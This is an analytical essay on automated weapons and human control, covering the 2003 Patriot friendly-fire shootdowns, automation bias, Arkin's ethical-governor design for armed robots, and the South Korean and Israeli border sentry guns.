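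Investigators also disagreed about what the batteries had detected. Central Command concluded that they had mistaken White's jet for a missile. Hawley says there was no missile and attributes the track to electromagnetic interference with the radar. The Patriot interceptor carries its own seeker for the final approach, and that seeker found the F/A-18. Both kinds of error seem to have happened during the war. Working for CBS-11 News (2004), a reporter embedded with a Patriot battery found evidence that its radars showed friendly aircraft as incoming missiles. In an account on the AI Incident Database, he also describes tracks of objects that did not exist, and a Raytheon technician who burst into a command post shouting "Don't shoot!"

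According to the quoted parts of the summary, the centre "had to quickly launch", but they give no figure for the time available beforehand. There was almost no time after launch. White radioed that he could see the missiles, and by his father's account they hit him in less than 10 seconds. An Army board thought the tactical director should have aborted the missiles and recommended a reprimand. Hawley considered that unfair because he doubted the crew knew they were shooting at an aircraft. Central Command decided against any punishment. There was a better chance to save White earlier, when somebody could have switched the batteries to semi-automatic before making the launchers ready.

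### Four causes that need different remedies

The Board was clear that a working Mode 4 transponder would have saved the Tornado. If Hawley is right, it would not have saved White, because the track was false and there was no aircraft there to answer a challenge. Narrower criteria for classifying anti-radiation missiles would probably have excluded a descending bomber, but they would not apply to a false ballistic missile track.

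The Patriot crew that shot down the Tornado had no links to other units, and the Board thought that a wider picture would have made them more likely to recognise a friendly aircraft. The units that killed White could talk to one another, but doing so made them more confident in their mistake. A second Patriot was weak confirmation because two batteries with the same kind of radar and the same software can easily make the same error. An independent sensor, or a call to whoever was tracking the Navy's aircraft, would have been more useful.

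In each of the shootdowns, the crew trusted the machine. Operational tests had already shown that Patriot sometimes misclassified tracks, but Hawley found that operator training never covered this. The Defense Science Board (2005), a committee that advises the Pentagon, described a largely automatic system whose operators had learned to trust the software. It judged the system suited to a heavy missile attack but a poor match for the war in Iraq, where Patriot units engaged nine ballistic missiles in 30 days while coalition aircraft flew about 41,000 sorties.

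A system can be very reliable and still be dangerous to trust. US Patriot units wrongly shot down two aircraft in 41,000 sorties, or about one in 20,000, but they carried out only 11 engagements, so 18 per cent of their engagements were against their own side. With so few engagements, the underlying rate is very uncertain and could be anywhere from about 2 to 52 per cent. An operator looking at a hostile symbol needs to know how often such symbols are wrong, not how many friendly aircraft pass safely. When nearly everything in the sky is friendly, even rare errors make up a large share of the alarms.

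### Why Hawley distrusts human monitors

The shootdowns did not surprise Hawley. In 1992 he had drafted a paper warning the Army about using Patriot in automatic mode, but it had no effect. The updated version, Hawley, Mares and Giammanco (2005), in *The Human Side of Automation*, explains why watching a machine is harder than it sounds. Designers tend to automate whatever they can and leave the rest to the operator. The operator's job is then mostly to stare at a screen on which nothing happens, which even motivated people struggle to do for more than about half an hour. Keeping a log doesn't solve the problem, because people can fill it in without thinking.

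When something goes wrong, the operator has to work out the situation from scratch and then overrule a machine that has usually been right. A general who asked for Hawley's help described the job as "23 hours and 59 minutes of boredom followed by one minute of panic." The operator also gets less practice than someone who runs the system by hand, but has to handle the hard cases. Hawley therefore thinks automation can increase the need for training. He argues that an automated system with a badly trained crew is in effect fully automatic, even if the rules require human control. He complains that officials have counted little more than "a warm body" at the console as control.

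The argument about boredom does not fit the Tornado shootdown especially well, because the Patriot crew noticed the track, challenged it and acted within their rules. They lacked a reason to doubt the symbol and a good way to check it. Hawley's points about training and misplaced trust explain the shootdown better, and laboratory experiments on automation bias are also relevant to them. His claim to have predicted the disaster deserves some caution because the account is his own. He concedes that his field can predict what kinds of error will occur, but not when or how often.

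A more recent case supports him that stepping in is difficult. In December 2024 the cruiser USS *Gettysburg* shot down an American F/A-18 that its crew had mistaken for a missile. Marine Corps Times' *Five minutes of chaos* (2025) describes a voice on the radio pleading "Stop shooting at us", yet the officer in charge of the watch gave no order to cease fire for almost five minutes after the first report of the engagement, much longer than the Patriot crews had to decide in 2003.

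People also make mistakes when firing is not automatic. Two days after the Tornado was shot down, an American F-16 pilot fired a missile at a Patriot radar because he believed it had targeted him. The missile damaged the radar but hurt nobody.

### The case for letting the machine fire

Supporters of automatic defence reply that a careful human decision may come too late to stop a fast missile. Analysts at the Center for Strategic and Budgetary Assessments, quoted in Missile Defense Advocacy Alliance's *47 Seconds From Hell*, proposed that autonomous systems engage most threats at a distance of 10 to 40 nautical miles. A supersonic missile can cross that distance in less than a minute. If dozens arrive together, operators who insist on approving each shot will let some through.

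Patriot's record against missiles in 2003 supports its defenders. The Defense Science Board counted eight of the nine engagements as successes and the ninth as a probable one, and none of those missiles killed anyone or did any damage. The coalition had feared chemical warheads. Nobody can say how many people the missiles would have killed, but it could easily have been far more than the three aircrew who died in the shootdowns. Crews let another six Iraqi missiles go because of where they were expected to land, according to Arms Control Today's *Patriot Scorecard Mixed; PAC-3 Use Limited*.

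After White's death, the Air Force barred Patriot units from firing, even in self-defence, without an Air Force controller's approval. Ballistic missiles often arrive too soon for that, so in Hawley's view the order effectively ended Patriot's part in the war. Iraq happened to fire no more ballistic missiles after the order.

Hawley accepts most of this. He supports near-autonomous operation against a mass attack and warns that operators can trust a machine too little as well as too much. He objects to using that mode when many friendly aircraft are flying, and he seems right. The need for speed justifies automatic fire at a ballistic missile about to hit a town, but it is a much weaker reason to fire automatically at a lone track that fits very broad criteria, when the crew may have a minute to check with someone.

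### What the Army changed

The Army revised Patriot's software and added oversight to the chain of people who approve a shot. It tested a larger battalion command post, the Fire Coordination Center, because it believed two people in a van were no longer enough. Instructors began teaching crews that the system can be wrong and how to question its classifications. The RAF Board's reviewer recommended an IFF check after every take-off and a cockpit warning for every kind of transponder failure.

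The results were mixed. Hawley wrote that during a 2006 test of the new software, crews again shot at friendly aircraft "all-too-frequently" in the simulated battles. In 2017 he wrote that such errors still turned up in tests, especially when events did not follow the script. Training was not much longer than before, and the Army still moved operators on before they became really proficient. The Air Force still had the authority to approve Patriot's shots.

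Americans for Responsible Innovation's *Hands on the Trigger* (2026) argues that the conditions for meaningful oversight are "largely fixed" once a weapon is in service. Patriot is a partial exception, because the Army changed its software, training and command arrangements after the shootdowns. But the work was slow, and about fifteen years of upgrades before 2003 had not solved the problem.

### From aircraft to people on the ground

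Defenders of automatic weapons such as C-RAM often point out that these weapons target objects rather than people. The same was true of Patriot in 2003, whose crews believed they were firing at missiles. A rule that allows automatic fire only at objects therefore protects people only as well as the software can distinguish objects with people inside from those without.

Distinguishing friend from enemy is harder on the ground than in the air. A friendly aircraft carries a transponder, follows published routes and usually has a flight plan. A farmer has none of these, so his failure to answer a challenge doesn't indicate whether he is an enemy. Soldiers could carry transponders, but that would protect only soldiers. In most towns civilians greatly outnumber fighters, as friendly aircraft outnumbered missiles over Iraq, so even a low error rate could produce many false alarms for each real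 one.

The argument from speed is also weaker on the ground. A guard may have most of a minute to judge a person approaching on foot, as with the running man in the earlier example, and a guard watching through a robot's camera can usually wait. There are exceptions, such as a car bomb close to a gate. But copying Patriot's automatic mode onto a robot guarding a street would repeat the mistake of taking that mode from Safeguard. In both cases, the software moves from a place where almost anything approaching is hostile to one where almost nothing is.

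## Arkin's proposal for a robot that obeys the laws of war

Ronald Arkin, a roboticist at the Georgia Institute of Technology, thinks a robot could eventually behave better on such a street than a frightened or angry soldier. In 2006 he proposed a project on the ethics of armed robots to the US Army Research Office, which gave him $300,000 over three years, according to Communications of the ACM. Between 2007 and 2009 he and his students designed software to stop a robot from firing whenever the shot would break the laws of war. His work is probably the most careful case anyone has made for letting a machine decide to shoot at people.

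Arkin (2013) writes that he is no advocate of war or of armed robots, but that he sees their use as "largely inevitable". Arkin, Ulam and Wagner (2016) describe humans as "progressively pushed further downstream" in the decisions of autonomous systems. Arkin wanted to build restraint into the machine rather than try to reverse that trend.

### What soldiers in Iraq told the Army

In *The Case for Ethical Autonomy in Unmanned Systems*, Arkin expects robots to be more ethical than soldiers, though not perfectly ethical. His main evidence is the 2006 survey that Shay used to argue against armed robots. It was the first of the Army's mental health surveys in Iraq to ask about battlefield ethics, according to the U.S. Army's *Defense Department Releases Mental Health Assessment Findings*. The figures on torture below come from the Los Angeles Times' *Long tours in Iraq may be a minefield for mental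 health*, and the rest come from Arkin, who copied them from the survey.

| | Soldiers | Marines |
|---|---|---|
| Agreed that non-combatants should be treated with dignity and respect | 47% | 38% |
| Would allow torture to save a comrade's life | 41% | 44% |
| Did not agree that they would report a comrade for injuring or killing an innocent non-combatant | 45% | 60% |
| Would report a comrade for needlessly damaging property | 43% | 30% |
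| Had faced an ethical situation and not known how to respond | 28% | 31% |

The 10 per cent who admitted to mistreatment had hit or kicked a non-combatant or needlessly damaged property. About 17 per cent thought troops should treat all non-combatants as insurgents, and just under 10 per cent said their unit changed its rules of engagement to get the job done. Very angry troops were about twice as likely to mistreat people.

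These numbers are troubling, but they mostly measure attitudes, and the mistreatment they record is far less serious than killing. They do not show how many Iraqi civilians soldiers killed out of cruelty and how many by honest mistake. The Army's answer was better training, which is cheaper than a new kind of robot. Arkin doubts that training is enough, and the last row of the table supports him, because those troops said they had received ethics training.

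Shay and Arkin disagree less than it might seem, because Shay was writing about remotely operated robots, where an angry soldier still decides to fire. Arkin also worries about operators who kill from a great distance and feel nothing. His solution is to let the robot decide whether to fire instead of the angry person, although somebody angry or careless could still write the robot's rules.

Arkin also argues that robots can have better sensors than people and combine more information before they fire. They do not feel fear, and they need not ignore evidence that contradicts what they expect, as the crew of the *Vincennes* may have done. A robot working beside soldiers could report their crimes. All of this is plausible, but a system without fear or anger can still misidentify a target, as Patriot's software did when it labelled a Tornado as a missile.

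One of Arkin's examples does not support his case. He cites an old claim that only 15 per cent of the American soldiers interviewed after fighting in the Second World War had fired at the enemy. Historians have challenged the figure, and even if it is right, a soldier who cannot bring himself to shoot is not committing a crime.

### A robot that can wait

Arkin's most important premise is that a robot does not have to protect itself, so it can hold its fire until it is sure. This is the usual reply to Shay, applied to software instead of an operator. Arkin, Wagner and Duncan (2009) conclude in *Responsibility and Lethality for Unmanned Systems* that a robot should never be able to plead self-defence for killing a civilian.

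If they are right, the decision window need not shrink. In the earlier example, the guards had 55 seconds to judge the running man because they had to stop him 100 metres from the gate. If the robot is the only thing he could harm, that distance falls to zero and the window grows to 400/5 − 5, or 75 seconds. Even then the robot can hold its fire, let the man reach it and see what he does.

The extra time disappears if there are people behind the gate. Arkin and colleagues accept that a robot may have to defend soldiers under attack. The time available to decide then depends on the danger to the soldiers, even if the robot itself is expendable.

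A bigger problem for Arkin's case is that a robot that a soldier drives remotely can wait just as safely, because nobody is inside it either. The operator could use the 75 seconds to make the decision. Arkin's premise is therefore a good argument for sending a robot instead of a person, but it does not show that the robot should decide.

In a chapter of UNODA (2017), a collection from the UN Office for Disarmament Affairs, Arkin also argues that robots will have to keep working when the enemy cuts their communications, and that human decisions will be too slow for future weapons. The second claim is hard to reconcile with the idea of a patient robot. A robot can calculate quickly and then wait, but an army that buys it to shoot faster may not want it to wait. Armies also have reasons to protect an expensive armed robot, particularly if someone can disable it with a blanket. Arkin and colleagues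 admit that nobody can guarantee that armies will build robots that sacrifice themselves.

### How the governor works

Arkin, Ulam and Duncan (2009) call the central piece of software the "ethical governor", after the device that keeps a steam engine within safe limits. The governor sits between the part of the robot's software that proposes actions and the part that operates the weapon, so every proposed shot has to pass through it.

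1. It turns data from the sensors and the mission plan into simple statements, such as "the target is inside the permitted zone" or "the target is near a hospital".
2. It checks how certain the robot is that the target is a combatant. If the certainty is below a threshold that people set before the mission, the robot may not fire, though it can move to get a better look.
3. It checks the forbidding constraints, which come from the laws of war and the mission's rules of engagement. If any of them applies, it blocks the shot.
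4. It checks the obliging constraints, which list what the mission requires the robot to attack. At least one has to apply, because it is not enough that the attack would be legal.
5. It looks for a weapon and an aiming point that keep civilian harm within a limit, which depends on how important the target is.
6. It either lets the shot through or suppresses it and tells the operator which rule was the reason.

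In symbols, the robot may fire only if

C ∧ ¬(F₁ ∨ F₂ ∨ … ∨ Fₘ) ∧ (O₁ ∨ O₂ ∨ … ∨ Oₙ) ∧ P

where C means that the robot is certain enough of its target, each F is a prohibition that applies, each O is an obligation that applies, and P means that the expected civilian harm is within the limit. A single prohibition blocks the shot, whatever the obligations. If nothing on either list applies, the robot holds its fire, which is a much safer default than Patriot's automatic mode. The weak point is the list of prohibitions, because the governor cannot enforce a rule that nobody wrote down.

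Arkin and colleagues tested the governor on a simulated aircraft, not a ground robot. One scenario was based on a 2006 event in which the American military declined to bomb a group of Taliban at a funeral. In the simulation, the aircraft finds enemy fighters gathered in a cemetery and its software proposes an attack. The governor records that the target is a confirmed group of fighters, inside the permitted zone and near a cultural landmark. The laws of war protect cultural property, and the programmers had classed the cemetery as cultural property, so a prohibition applies. The governor suppresses the attack without checking the obligations or estimating civilian harm.

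The governor's logic worked, but the simulation labelled the mourners as fighters in advance, and identifying fighters is the hard part. At a real funeral, some mourners might be the dead man's relatives. The human commanders in 2006 made the same decision without a governor.

Another of Arkin's examples, taken from a video, makes a better case for the idea. An American Apache helicopter crew fires at three men planting a bomb, killing two and wounding the third. Somebody then tells the pilot to kill the wounded man. Under its rules, the governor would reclassify a wounded fighter as a non-combatant and send friendly troops a request to take him prisoner. A robot with this governor would have refused the human order to kill him, if its sensors could recognise the wound.

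### The override and the responsibility adviser

An operator can overrule the governor in either direction. Arkin and colleagues write this with a logical operation called "exclusive or", in which the override flips whatever the governor has decided:

final permission = governor's permission ⊕ operator's override

An operator can stop a shot at once from the console, without giving a reason. Firing a shot that the governor has forbidden requires coded approval from two people, ideally the operator and a superior. The operator must first read and tick off each rule the shot would break, and the system then reports the override to military lawyers and international authorities. Arkin and colleagues suggest that it may be wiser to leave out this override, so that the system can only err by not firing.

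If the override simply reverses the governor's decision, the formula could permit a shot that the operator meant to stop. For example, the governor might permit a shot and the operator might press the override to prevent it. If new evidence made the governor withdraw its permission at the same instant, the override would turn that refusal back into permission. The two-person rule should prevent this, provided the software treats "stop" and "fire anyway" as separate commands.

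Before the mission, the operator must go through the "responsibility adviser", a program that checks the operator's identity and training, then shows each obligation in plain words with examples from past cases. The operator ticks each one, reviews any prohibitions that have changed since training, and types their name to accept responsibility. This is meant to close the responsibility gap, in which a machine wrongly kills someone and nobody can fairly be blamed.

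In the published test, one of the experimenters posed as a new user, and the program displayed the right rules. This showed that the screens worked, but not that soldiers would make better decisions after reading them. Soldiers might also accept the rules without reading them, as people often do with software licences.

The adviser also changes when human judgement takes place. Operators can spend as long as they like on the rules before the mission. Once it starts, they can stop a shot, but Arkin and colleagues do not describe any fixed pause before firing, so an operator could have almost no time to judge the person the robot is targeting.

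### Telling a fighter from a civilian

The governor depends on its second step, the robot's certainty about its target. Noel Sharkey (2009), in *Weapons of Indiscriminate Lethality*, argued that robots could not tell combatants from non-combatants, and Sharkey (2012) argued for prohibiting autonomous weapons. A camera can detect a human shape and perhaps a rifle, but in a war without uniforms, whether someone is a lawful target depends on what he is doing and why. A man with a rifle may be a fighter, a shopkeeper afraid of looters, or a fighter trying to surrender. Someone digging beside a road may be burying a bomb or mending a pipe. People infer these intentions from context and from what they know about other people, but sensors cannot measure them.

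Arkin largely accepted that this was true at the time. According to Georgia Tech's *Military Robots for the 'War After Next'* (2009), he said that the necessary technology did not yet exist but that he saw no fundamental limitation. He and his colleagues called accurate identification "a major assumption" of the research. He also planned to start with easier places. Slashdot's *Robot Warriors Will Get a Guide To Ethics*, summarising a news report, gives the example of a war zone that all the civilians have left, where anyone who shoots at the robot is a legitimate target. But some civilians nearly always stay, often because they are too old or ill to leave.

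A high threshold for certainty does not solve the problem by itself, because rare errors cause the same trouble here as they did for Patriot over Iraq. Suppose that 100 of the 10,000 people in a town are fighters, and that the software labels both fighters and civilians correctly 95 per cent of the time. It will flag 95 fighters and 495 civilians as fighters, so about 84 per cent of the people it flags will be civilians. "95 per cent certain" is a safe standard only if the calculation behind it includes how rare fighters are in that town.

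Sharkey's objection is now weaker when the robot has to recognise tanks, uniforms and visible weapons, because recognition software has improved enormously since 2009, but it is still strong when the robot has to judge intent. Arkin's best answer is to combine identification with waiting. A robot that fires only at people who are already shooting does not have to guess what they might do next. It would make far fewer mistakes than one that looks for suspicious men, though it would still have to recognise that Sharkey's goatherd is shooting at a wolf.

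### Weighing civilian lives

In its fifth step, the governor estimates civilian harm. People rate each target's military importance from 1 to 5. At level 1 the governor permits no civilian harm or damage, at level 2 a "low" amount, at levels 3 and 4 a "medium" amount, and at level 5 a "high" amount. Arkin and colleagues made up these limits for the demonstration and did not specify in their table how many deaths each word stands for.

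In a second scenario, the simulated aircraft, carrying four Hellfire missiles and two 500-pound bombs, finds an enemy convoy between a hospital, a crowded block of flats and a parked taxi. The governor finds a place to drop a bomb that would spare both buildings but might kill the people in the taxi, and it permits the attack.

The published algorithm starts with the most effective weapon and tries a weaker one only if the first would do too much harm. In the invented figures for the test, a bomb has a 90 per cent chance of destroying a small convoy and can hurt civilians up to 2,000 feet away. A Hellfire missile has a 20 per cent chance and can hurt civilians up to 20 feet away. If each missile's chance is independent, four would have about a 59 per cent chance of destroying the convoy, and they might well have spared the taxi. The software did not evaluate that option because the bomb had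 already passed the check for excessive harm.

The convoy's destruction became 31 percentage points more likely, at the risk of killing the people in the taxi. That trade-off may or may not be proportionate, and the rule of precaution arguably required the attacker to consider the missiles. In the simulation, a programmer determined the choice of weapon by setting the order in which the software tried them.

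Critics say that proportionality is not a calculation. Military gain and dead civilians have no common unit, and the value of destroying a convoy can change within minutes if, for example, it turns back. In *On banning autonomous weapon systems* (2012), the philosopher of technology Peter Asaro argues for banning autonomous weapons partly on this ground. He reads the legal rules of distinction, proportionality and military necessity as implicitly requiring human judgement.

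A supporter of Arkin can reply that soldiers make the same comparison badly, in their heads and under fire, whereas a lawyer could read the algorithm and have it changed before the mission. That is a good reason to use software that warns a commander about civilian harm. It is a weaker reason to let the software approve the attack, because someone decided how important the target was before the taxi was there.

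### Whether a machine's decision violates dignity

Better sensors and algorithms might one day answer all of these objections, but some critics would still object. Asaro and Christof Heyns, a former UN special rapporteur on extrajudicial executions, argue that it violates a person's dignity for a machine to decide to kill them, even if it makes no mistakes. In a passage Symons quotes in *Banning killer robots*, Bonnie Docherty of Human Rights Watch argues that an algorithm translates human lives into numbers and so reduces its targets to objects, whether they are civilians or soldiers, and that a machine cannot understand what it is taking away. *Prohibiting Autonomous Weapons* puts this argument first in the case for a ban, and one attraction of the argument is that better engineering cannot fix the problem it raises.

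Heyns was writing about law enforcement when he called the use of unmanned systems an "affront to human dignity", his best-known words, as ICRC's *Autonomous weapon systems* (2018) makes clear. Police may kill only as a last resort and must consider the individual in front of them. In war, soldiers may lawfully kill an enemy combatant without any such consideration, so the argument needs another step before it applies to a battlefield.

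The dignity objection also seems to prove too much, since it would apply equally to an artillery crew firing at a map reference or a soldier laying a mine, neither of whom contemplates the people they kill. Amanda Sharkey (2018), in *Autonomous weapons systems, killer robots and human dignity*, lists philosophers who have criticised the reliance on dignity, including Dieter Birnbacher. Arkin can also point to the 2006 survey, in which fewer than half of the troops agreed that non-combatants deserved dignity and respect.

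The most direct reply to the dignity argument is that victims care more about surviving. Suppose that soldiers searching a district would wrongly kill ten people and robots would wrongly kill five. Most residents would surely choose the robots. Defenders of the argument can point out that people don't always prefer the more accurate procedure. A defendant might want a human judge even if a computer convicted fewer innocent people. But a defendant can appeal, and it is hard to believe that many families would accept five more deaths so that a human could make the decision. The dignity argument is a good reason to keep a person involved when people and machines are about equally accurate, but it is much weaker if the machines are clearly safer, which nobody has yet shown.

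Arkin (2009), in *An Ethical Basis for Autonomous System Deployment*, reports an online survey in which 56 per cent of respondents found it unacceptable for an autonomous robot to take a human life. The typical respondent was a young man who liked robots, so the general public may well be more hostile. In the same survey, 69 per cent thought robots would make wars easier to start. Arkin's governor would not prevent this, because it controls only how a robot fights once a war has begun.

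Arkin has supported a moratorium on using these weapons, rather than a ban, until they can meet the standards of the law. He and his critics therefore largely agree about what armies should do now, but they disagree about what would end the moratorium. Arkin would accept evidence that robots kill fewer civilians than human soldiers do, while no test result would satisfy someone who objects on grounds of dignity.

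### From the laboratory to the field

No army has publicly announced that it uses a weapon with a governor like Arkin's. In slides published by NDIA (2014), the American defence industry's association, Arkin listed the military's reasons for wanting robots, such as needing fewer soldiers and striking further away. He noted that reducing ethical violations "does not yet appear anywhere". In 2017 he told the UN that the field was still at an early stage of basic research and that battlefield use was probably "a decade or two away".

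Researchers have also applied the idea in less violent settings. Arkin's laboratory adapted the governor for a small robot that steps in when relations between a Parkinson's patient and a carer start to go wrong. Researchers at the US Naval Postgraduate School built similar checks into underwater vehicles to keep them out of forbidden areas.

More recent military work has moved towards measurement. In 2024 the Pentagon's research agency, DARPA, launched ASIMOV, a programme meant to produce tests of how ethically difficult a mission is and how well an autonomous system handles it. Such tests could supply the evidence needed under Arkin's moratorium, but they do not themselves restrain a weapon.

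Arkin and colleagues mention only briefly the part of their design that armies could use soonest. They suggest that when a person directly controls the weapon, the software should still check each shot. If it finds a violation, it displays a warning, and the operator has to pull the trigger a second time to fire. This would suit the remotely operated robots that armies already have, and it leaves the decision with a person. The warning and second pull might take a second or two, which is easy to spare for the operator judging the runner, who has 55 seconds, but harder for the operator facing the drone, who has only 5.

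## Sentry guns on the Korean and Gaza borders

Arkin wanted to start with places that civilians had left, and a closed border strip comes close to that. In the 2000s South Korea and Israel each developed a gun turret to guard such a strip. The turrets are fixed in place, but they were among the first land weapons that reportedly combined automatic detection of people with a gun. *Mapping the Development of Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2017), a survey by the Stockholm International Peace Research Institute (SIPRI), found only three models: the South Korean SGR-A1 and Super aEgis II, and the Israeli Sentry Tech.

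### The SGR-A1 and its password

South Korea began paying for the SGR-A1 sentry gun in 2003, and Samsung Techwin, then part of the Samsung group, had prototypes by 2006. The government wanted the gun to take over guard duty along the Demilitarised Zone (DMZ), a strip about 250 kilometres long and 4 kilometres wide that has separated the two Koreas since 1953.

*The South Korean Sentry* (Velez-Green, 2015) describes a sentry gun with three low-light cameras, heat and motion detectors, and software that can spot a person up to two miles away by day and one mile by night. *A Robotic Sentry For Korea's Demilitarized Zone* (Kumagai, 2007) reports that the software distinguishes people from animals and other objects. It cannot tell a soldier from a civilian because sentry guns recognise people mainly by heat and movement, according to SIPRI. The sentry is armed with a light machine gun with a range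 of about 800 metres.

The software treats anyone in the zone as an enemy. When it detects somebody, it issues a spoken challenge and waits for a password. If the person does not give the right one within a short time, the system can sound an alarm, fire rubber bullets or use the machine gun. An operator can also talk to the intruder through the turret and override the system. Early reports differed on these voice features. The Register (2007) reported no sign of speakers, microphones or any warning before the gun opened fire, but by 2010 the defence ministry listed voice recognition among the turret's functions.

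Silence does not show that somebody is an enemy, just as it did not when the Tornado failed to answer a Patriot crew's IFF challenge. A defector from the North would not know the password, and a shout from several hundred metres away may be hard for any microphone to pick up.

At night, a lone intruder walking at 1.5 metres per second would take almost nine minutes to get from the edge of the cameras' range to the edge of the gun's. A runner at 5 metres per second would take 160 seconds. Hills and trees would shorten both times, but an operator would usually still have long enough to look carefully and call an officer.

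### Who fires it

In *Autonomous Military Robotics*, a 2008 report for the US Navy's research office, Lin, Bekey and Abney wrote that either a soldier or the robot could fire the gun. Velez-Green lists several news organisations that reported the same. He also cites Myung Ho Yoo, who led Samsung's team and said in 2007 that the final decision to shoot "should be made by a human, not the robot". Velez-Green takes the word "should" to imply that the robot could make the decision.

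Samsung denied that its sentry robots could fire on their own. In 2007 the company said that a person had to turn a key before pressing the fire button, and in 2010 a spokesman said that the robots "cannot automatically fire". The company later said that a human in a remote bunker had to make the decision, according to TribLive's *Militaries' growing use of ground robots raises ethics concerns*. Engadget, covering the 2010 trial, also described robots that watched by themselves and alerted a command centre, where people controlled the guns. Even Human Rights Watch (2012), which campaigns against autonomous weapons, captioned a photograph of the turret by saying that it fires "if a human grants the command".

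Velez-Green concedes that outsiders cannot be sure. He argues that neither Samsung nor the South Korean government could have admitted to an automatic mode, because of the bad press. Their denials are therefore weak evidence, though they may still be true. The press reports are also weak evidence, since reporters may have copied one another, and Yoo's remark may only describe how his team designed the gun. The prototype already found and tracked people and needed only a signal to the trigger, so it probably could have fired by itself, but there is no good evidence that South Korea ever let it do so.

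The army seems to have used the turret only briefly. StrategyPage's *Humans 1, Technology 0* (2008) reported that the army halted its plans after a year-long test of sensors and armed robots, because the sensors failed to detect refugees and North Korean soldiers. The army tried again in 2010 with a unit that cost 400 million won (about $330,000). Agence France-Presse's *S. Korea Deploys Sentry Robot Along N. Korea Border* (2010) reported that the unit was at a guard post inside the DMZ. SIPRI says that South Korea never fielded the gun there, because the 1953 armistice bans weapons in the zone. The ban alone does not prove this, since both Koreas have long kept armed guard posts in the zone.

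*Killer robots* (Parkin, 2015) called Samsung's turret "now-defunct" in July 2015, and SIPRI listed it as retired two years later. TRENDS Research & Advisory, a think tank, has since described it in the present tense as a gun that people merely supervise, so the argument about its automatic mode has continued after its retirement.

### The turrets around Gaza

The Israeli company Rafael built Sentry Tech, which the army calls "See-Shoot", and Israel began installing it along the Gaza border in 2007. Aviation Week's *Israel Defends Gaza Border With Remote-Control Guns* describes how observers in a command centre activate machine guns on towers along the fence. A fibre-optic cable carries the picture to the observers, according to Ynetnews' *Automated border*.

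When a sensor detects movement, the turret's camera turns towards it so that an operator can find and follow the person. StrategyPage's *FemBots Roam The Desert* (2010) reports that the operators were mostly young women. If one of them decided she was looking at an intruder, she opened the top of the tower and raised the gun. The article also reports that the guns had killed dozens of "terrorists" who approached the towers, but it does not explain how anyone identified the dead.

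One control centre can run up to 15 guns. A heavy machine gun with a range of 2,000 metres covers at most 4 kilometres of fence, so 15 would just about cover the 60-kilometre Gaza border. StrategyPage estimates 16 or 17, with some overlap. A few operators can manage that many guns only if people seldom approach several towers at once.

Reports from 2007 were unclear about how automatic the system was. JTA's *Israel developing auto Gaza defenses* (2007) first said that sensors "would shoot anything" entering the strip, then that a remote operator could authorise the shot. TRT World quotes a clearer account by the journalist Barbara Opall-Rome. She reported that the designers intended a "closed loop", in which the sensors and guns would work without a person. A commanding officer would have to approve each shot until the 19- and 20-year-old operators had enough training and senior officers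 trusted the sensors.

Rafael says that a human operator still makes the final decision, and nobody has shown that the army ever let the guns fire without one. But according to Opall-Rome, the operator was there because of an order that the army expected to withdraw, so a change of policy might have been enough to remove the operator.

SIPRI listed Sentry Tech as in use in 2017. On 7 October 2023, Hamas used drones to knock out cameras, communications towers and some of the remote guns, and its fighters overran the base at Nahal Oz, where some of the observers worked. It is unclear how many of the guns Israel has since replaced.

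Supporters of autonomous fire can cite the attack because a gun that had lost its operator but still worked could have kept shooting. Autonomy would have made no difference to the guns that the drones destroyed. Within hours, the attackers were also taking Israeli hostages back across the same strip, and a gun that treated everybody there as an enemy might well have killed the hostages.

### Why an empty strip makes autonomous fire easier to defend

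Velez-Green makes the best case for letting a border gun fire by itself. He argues that anyone within range in the Korean DMZ is probably a combatant, because the zone is so heavily fortified that no civilians live there and most refugees from the North travel through China. He accepts that the same gun would do more harm than good on the US-Mexico border, where most people crossing pose no military threat.

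If he is right about who enters, the strip solves the problem that Patriot and Arkin's robot faced when enemies were rare. If 99 in 100 people in the strip were enemy soldiers, a gun that shot everyone would be wrong only once in 100 times, even if it could not recognise a soldier, because the fence would have kept almost everyone else out. According to SIPRI, some lawyers accept this reasoning if it is reasonable to assume that no civilians are present and the force is proportionate in the circumstances. The reasoning also partly explains why some states want legal limits on where, and for how long, such weapons may operate.

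The weak point is the claim about who enters. South Korea has a farming village, Daeseong-dong, inside the DMZ. StrategyPage (2010) mentions two North Korean incursions in 2006, but also a South Korean criminal who crossed northwards in 2009 to escape arrest. Three crossings are too few to give a rate, but they show that civilians do sometimes cross. During an invasion nearly everybody coming south would be a soldier. But a border gun is almost always operating on ordinary nights, when soldiers rarely cross and a lone figure is more likely to be a defector, a fugitive or somebody who is lost.

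The Gaza border area was never empty of civilians. Michigan Public (2016) reported that soldiers in the control room at Nahal Oz watched farmers leading donkeys on the same screens as suspected militants on motorcycles. Armies can also move the guns. The Los Angeles Times' *Israel deploys remote-controlled robotic guns in West Bank* (2022) described remote-controlled turrets at Al Arub, a crowded refugee camp. Residents said these had repeatedly covered the hillside in tear gas, and a shopkeeper said people had learned not to open their doors or windows. The emptiness of a border strip does not justify using the same setting in a camp.

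Even if only soldiers entered the strip, not all of them would be lawful targets, because the laws of war forbid attacks on people who are surrendering or too badly wounded to fight. In November 2017 a North Korean soldier ran across the line at Panmunjom while his own side shot at him, and he collapsed on the southern side. South Korean soldiers crawled out and dragged him to safety. He was an enemy soldier in uniform, and a gun that fired at every human shape would have fired at him too.

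The SGR-A1 could reportedly recognise somebody holding their arms up. That helps a healthy person who knows the gesture, but not someone who is unconscious or carrying a child. Sparrow (2015), in *Twenty Seconds to Comply*, argues that an army may use an autonomous weapon that cannot reliably recognise surrender if the target has little opportunity to surrender between launch and impact. Weapons that operate for long periods are harder to justify. A sentry gun's bullet arrives within seconds, but the gun may stay switched on for months, so it seems to be one of the harder cases.

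The people in the strip may also not be at war with anyone. In *Urgent Need for Treaty on Autonomous Weapon Systems*, the Harvard Law School International Human Rights Clinic expects autonomous weapons to spread to border control and police work, where human rights law applies. Guards there are not allowed to presume that a smuggler is an enemy and shoot him for failing to answer a challenge.

### Whether a faster gun prevents war

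Velez-Green also argues that an automatic gun would make North Korea less likely to attack, because waves of attackers could overwhelm operators who had to approve every shot. He admits that if the gun chose the wrong person, the operator would probably be too late to save the first victims and could only switch it off to prevent more deaths.

His worry about overload depends on each operator having several guns. SIPRI reports that the SGR-A1 needed at least two people per gun, an operator and a commander. With a range of 800 metres, roughly 160 guns would be needed to cover 250 kilometres of open ground, requiring about 320 people on duty at a time. South Korea already had thousands of soldiers on the line, enough to keep a person behind every gun.

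Deterrence also depends on what the enemy believes. Velez-Green thinks South Korea could not admit to having an automatic mode, but a mode that the manufacturer publicly denies would do little to deter an enemy, except perhaps by leaving them unsure whether it exists.

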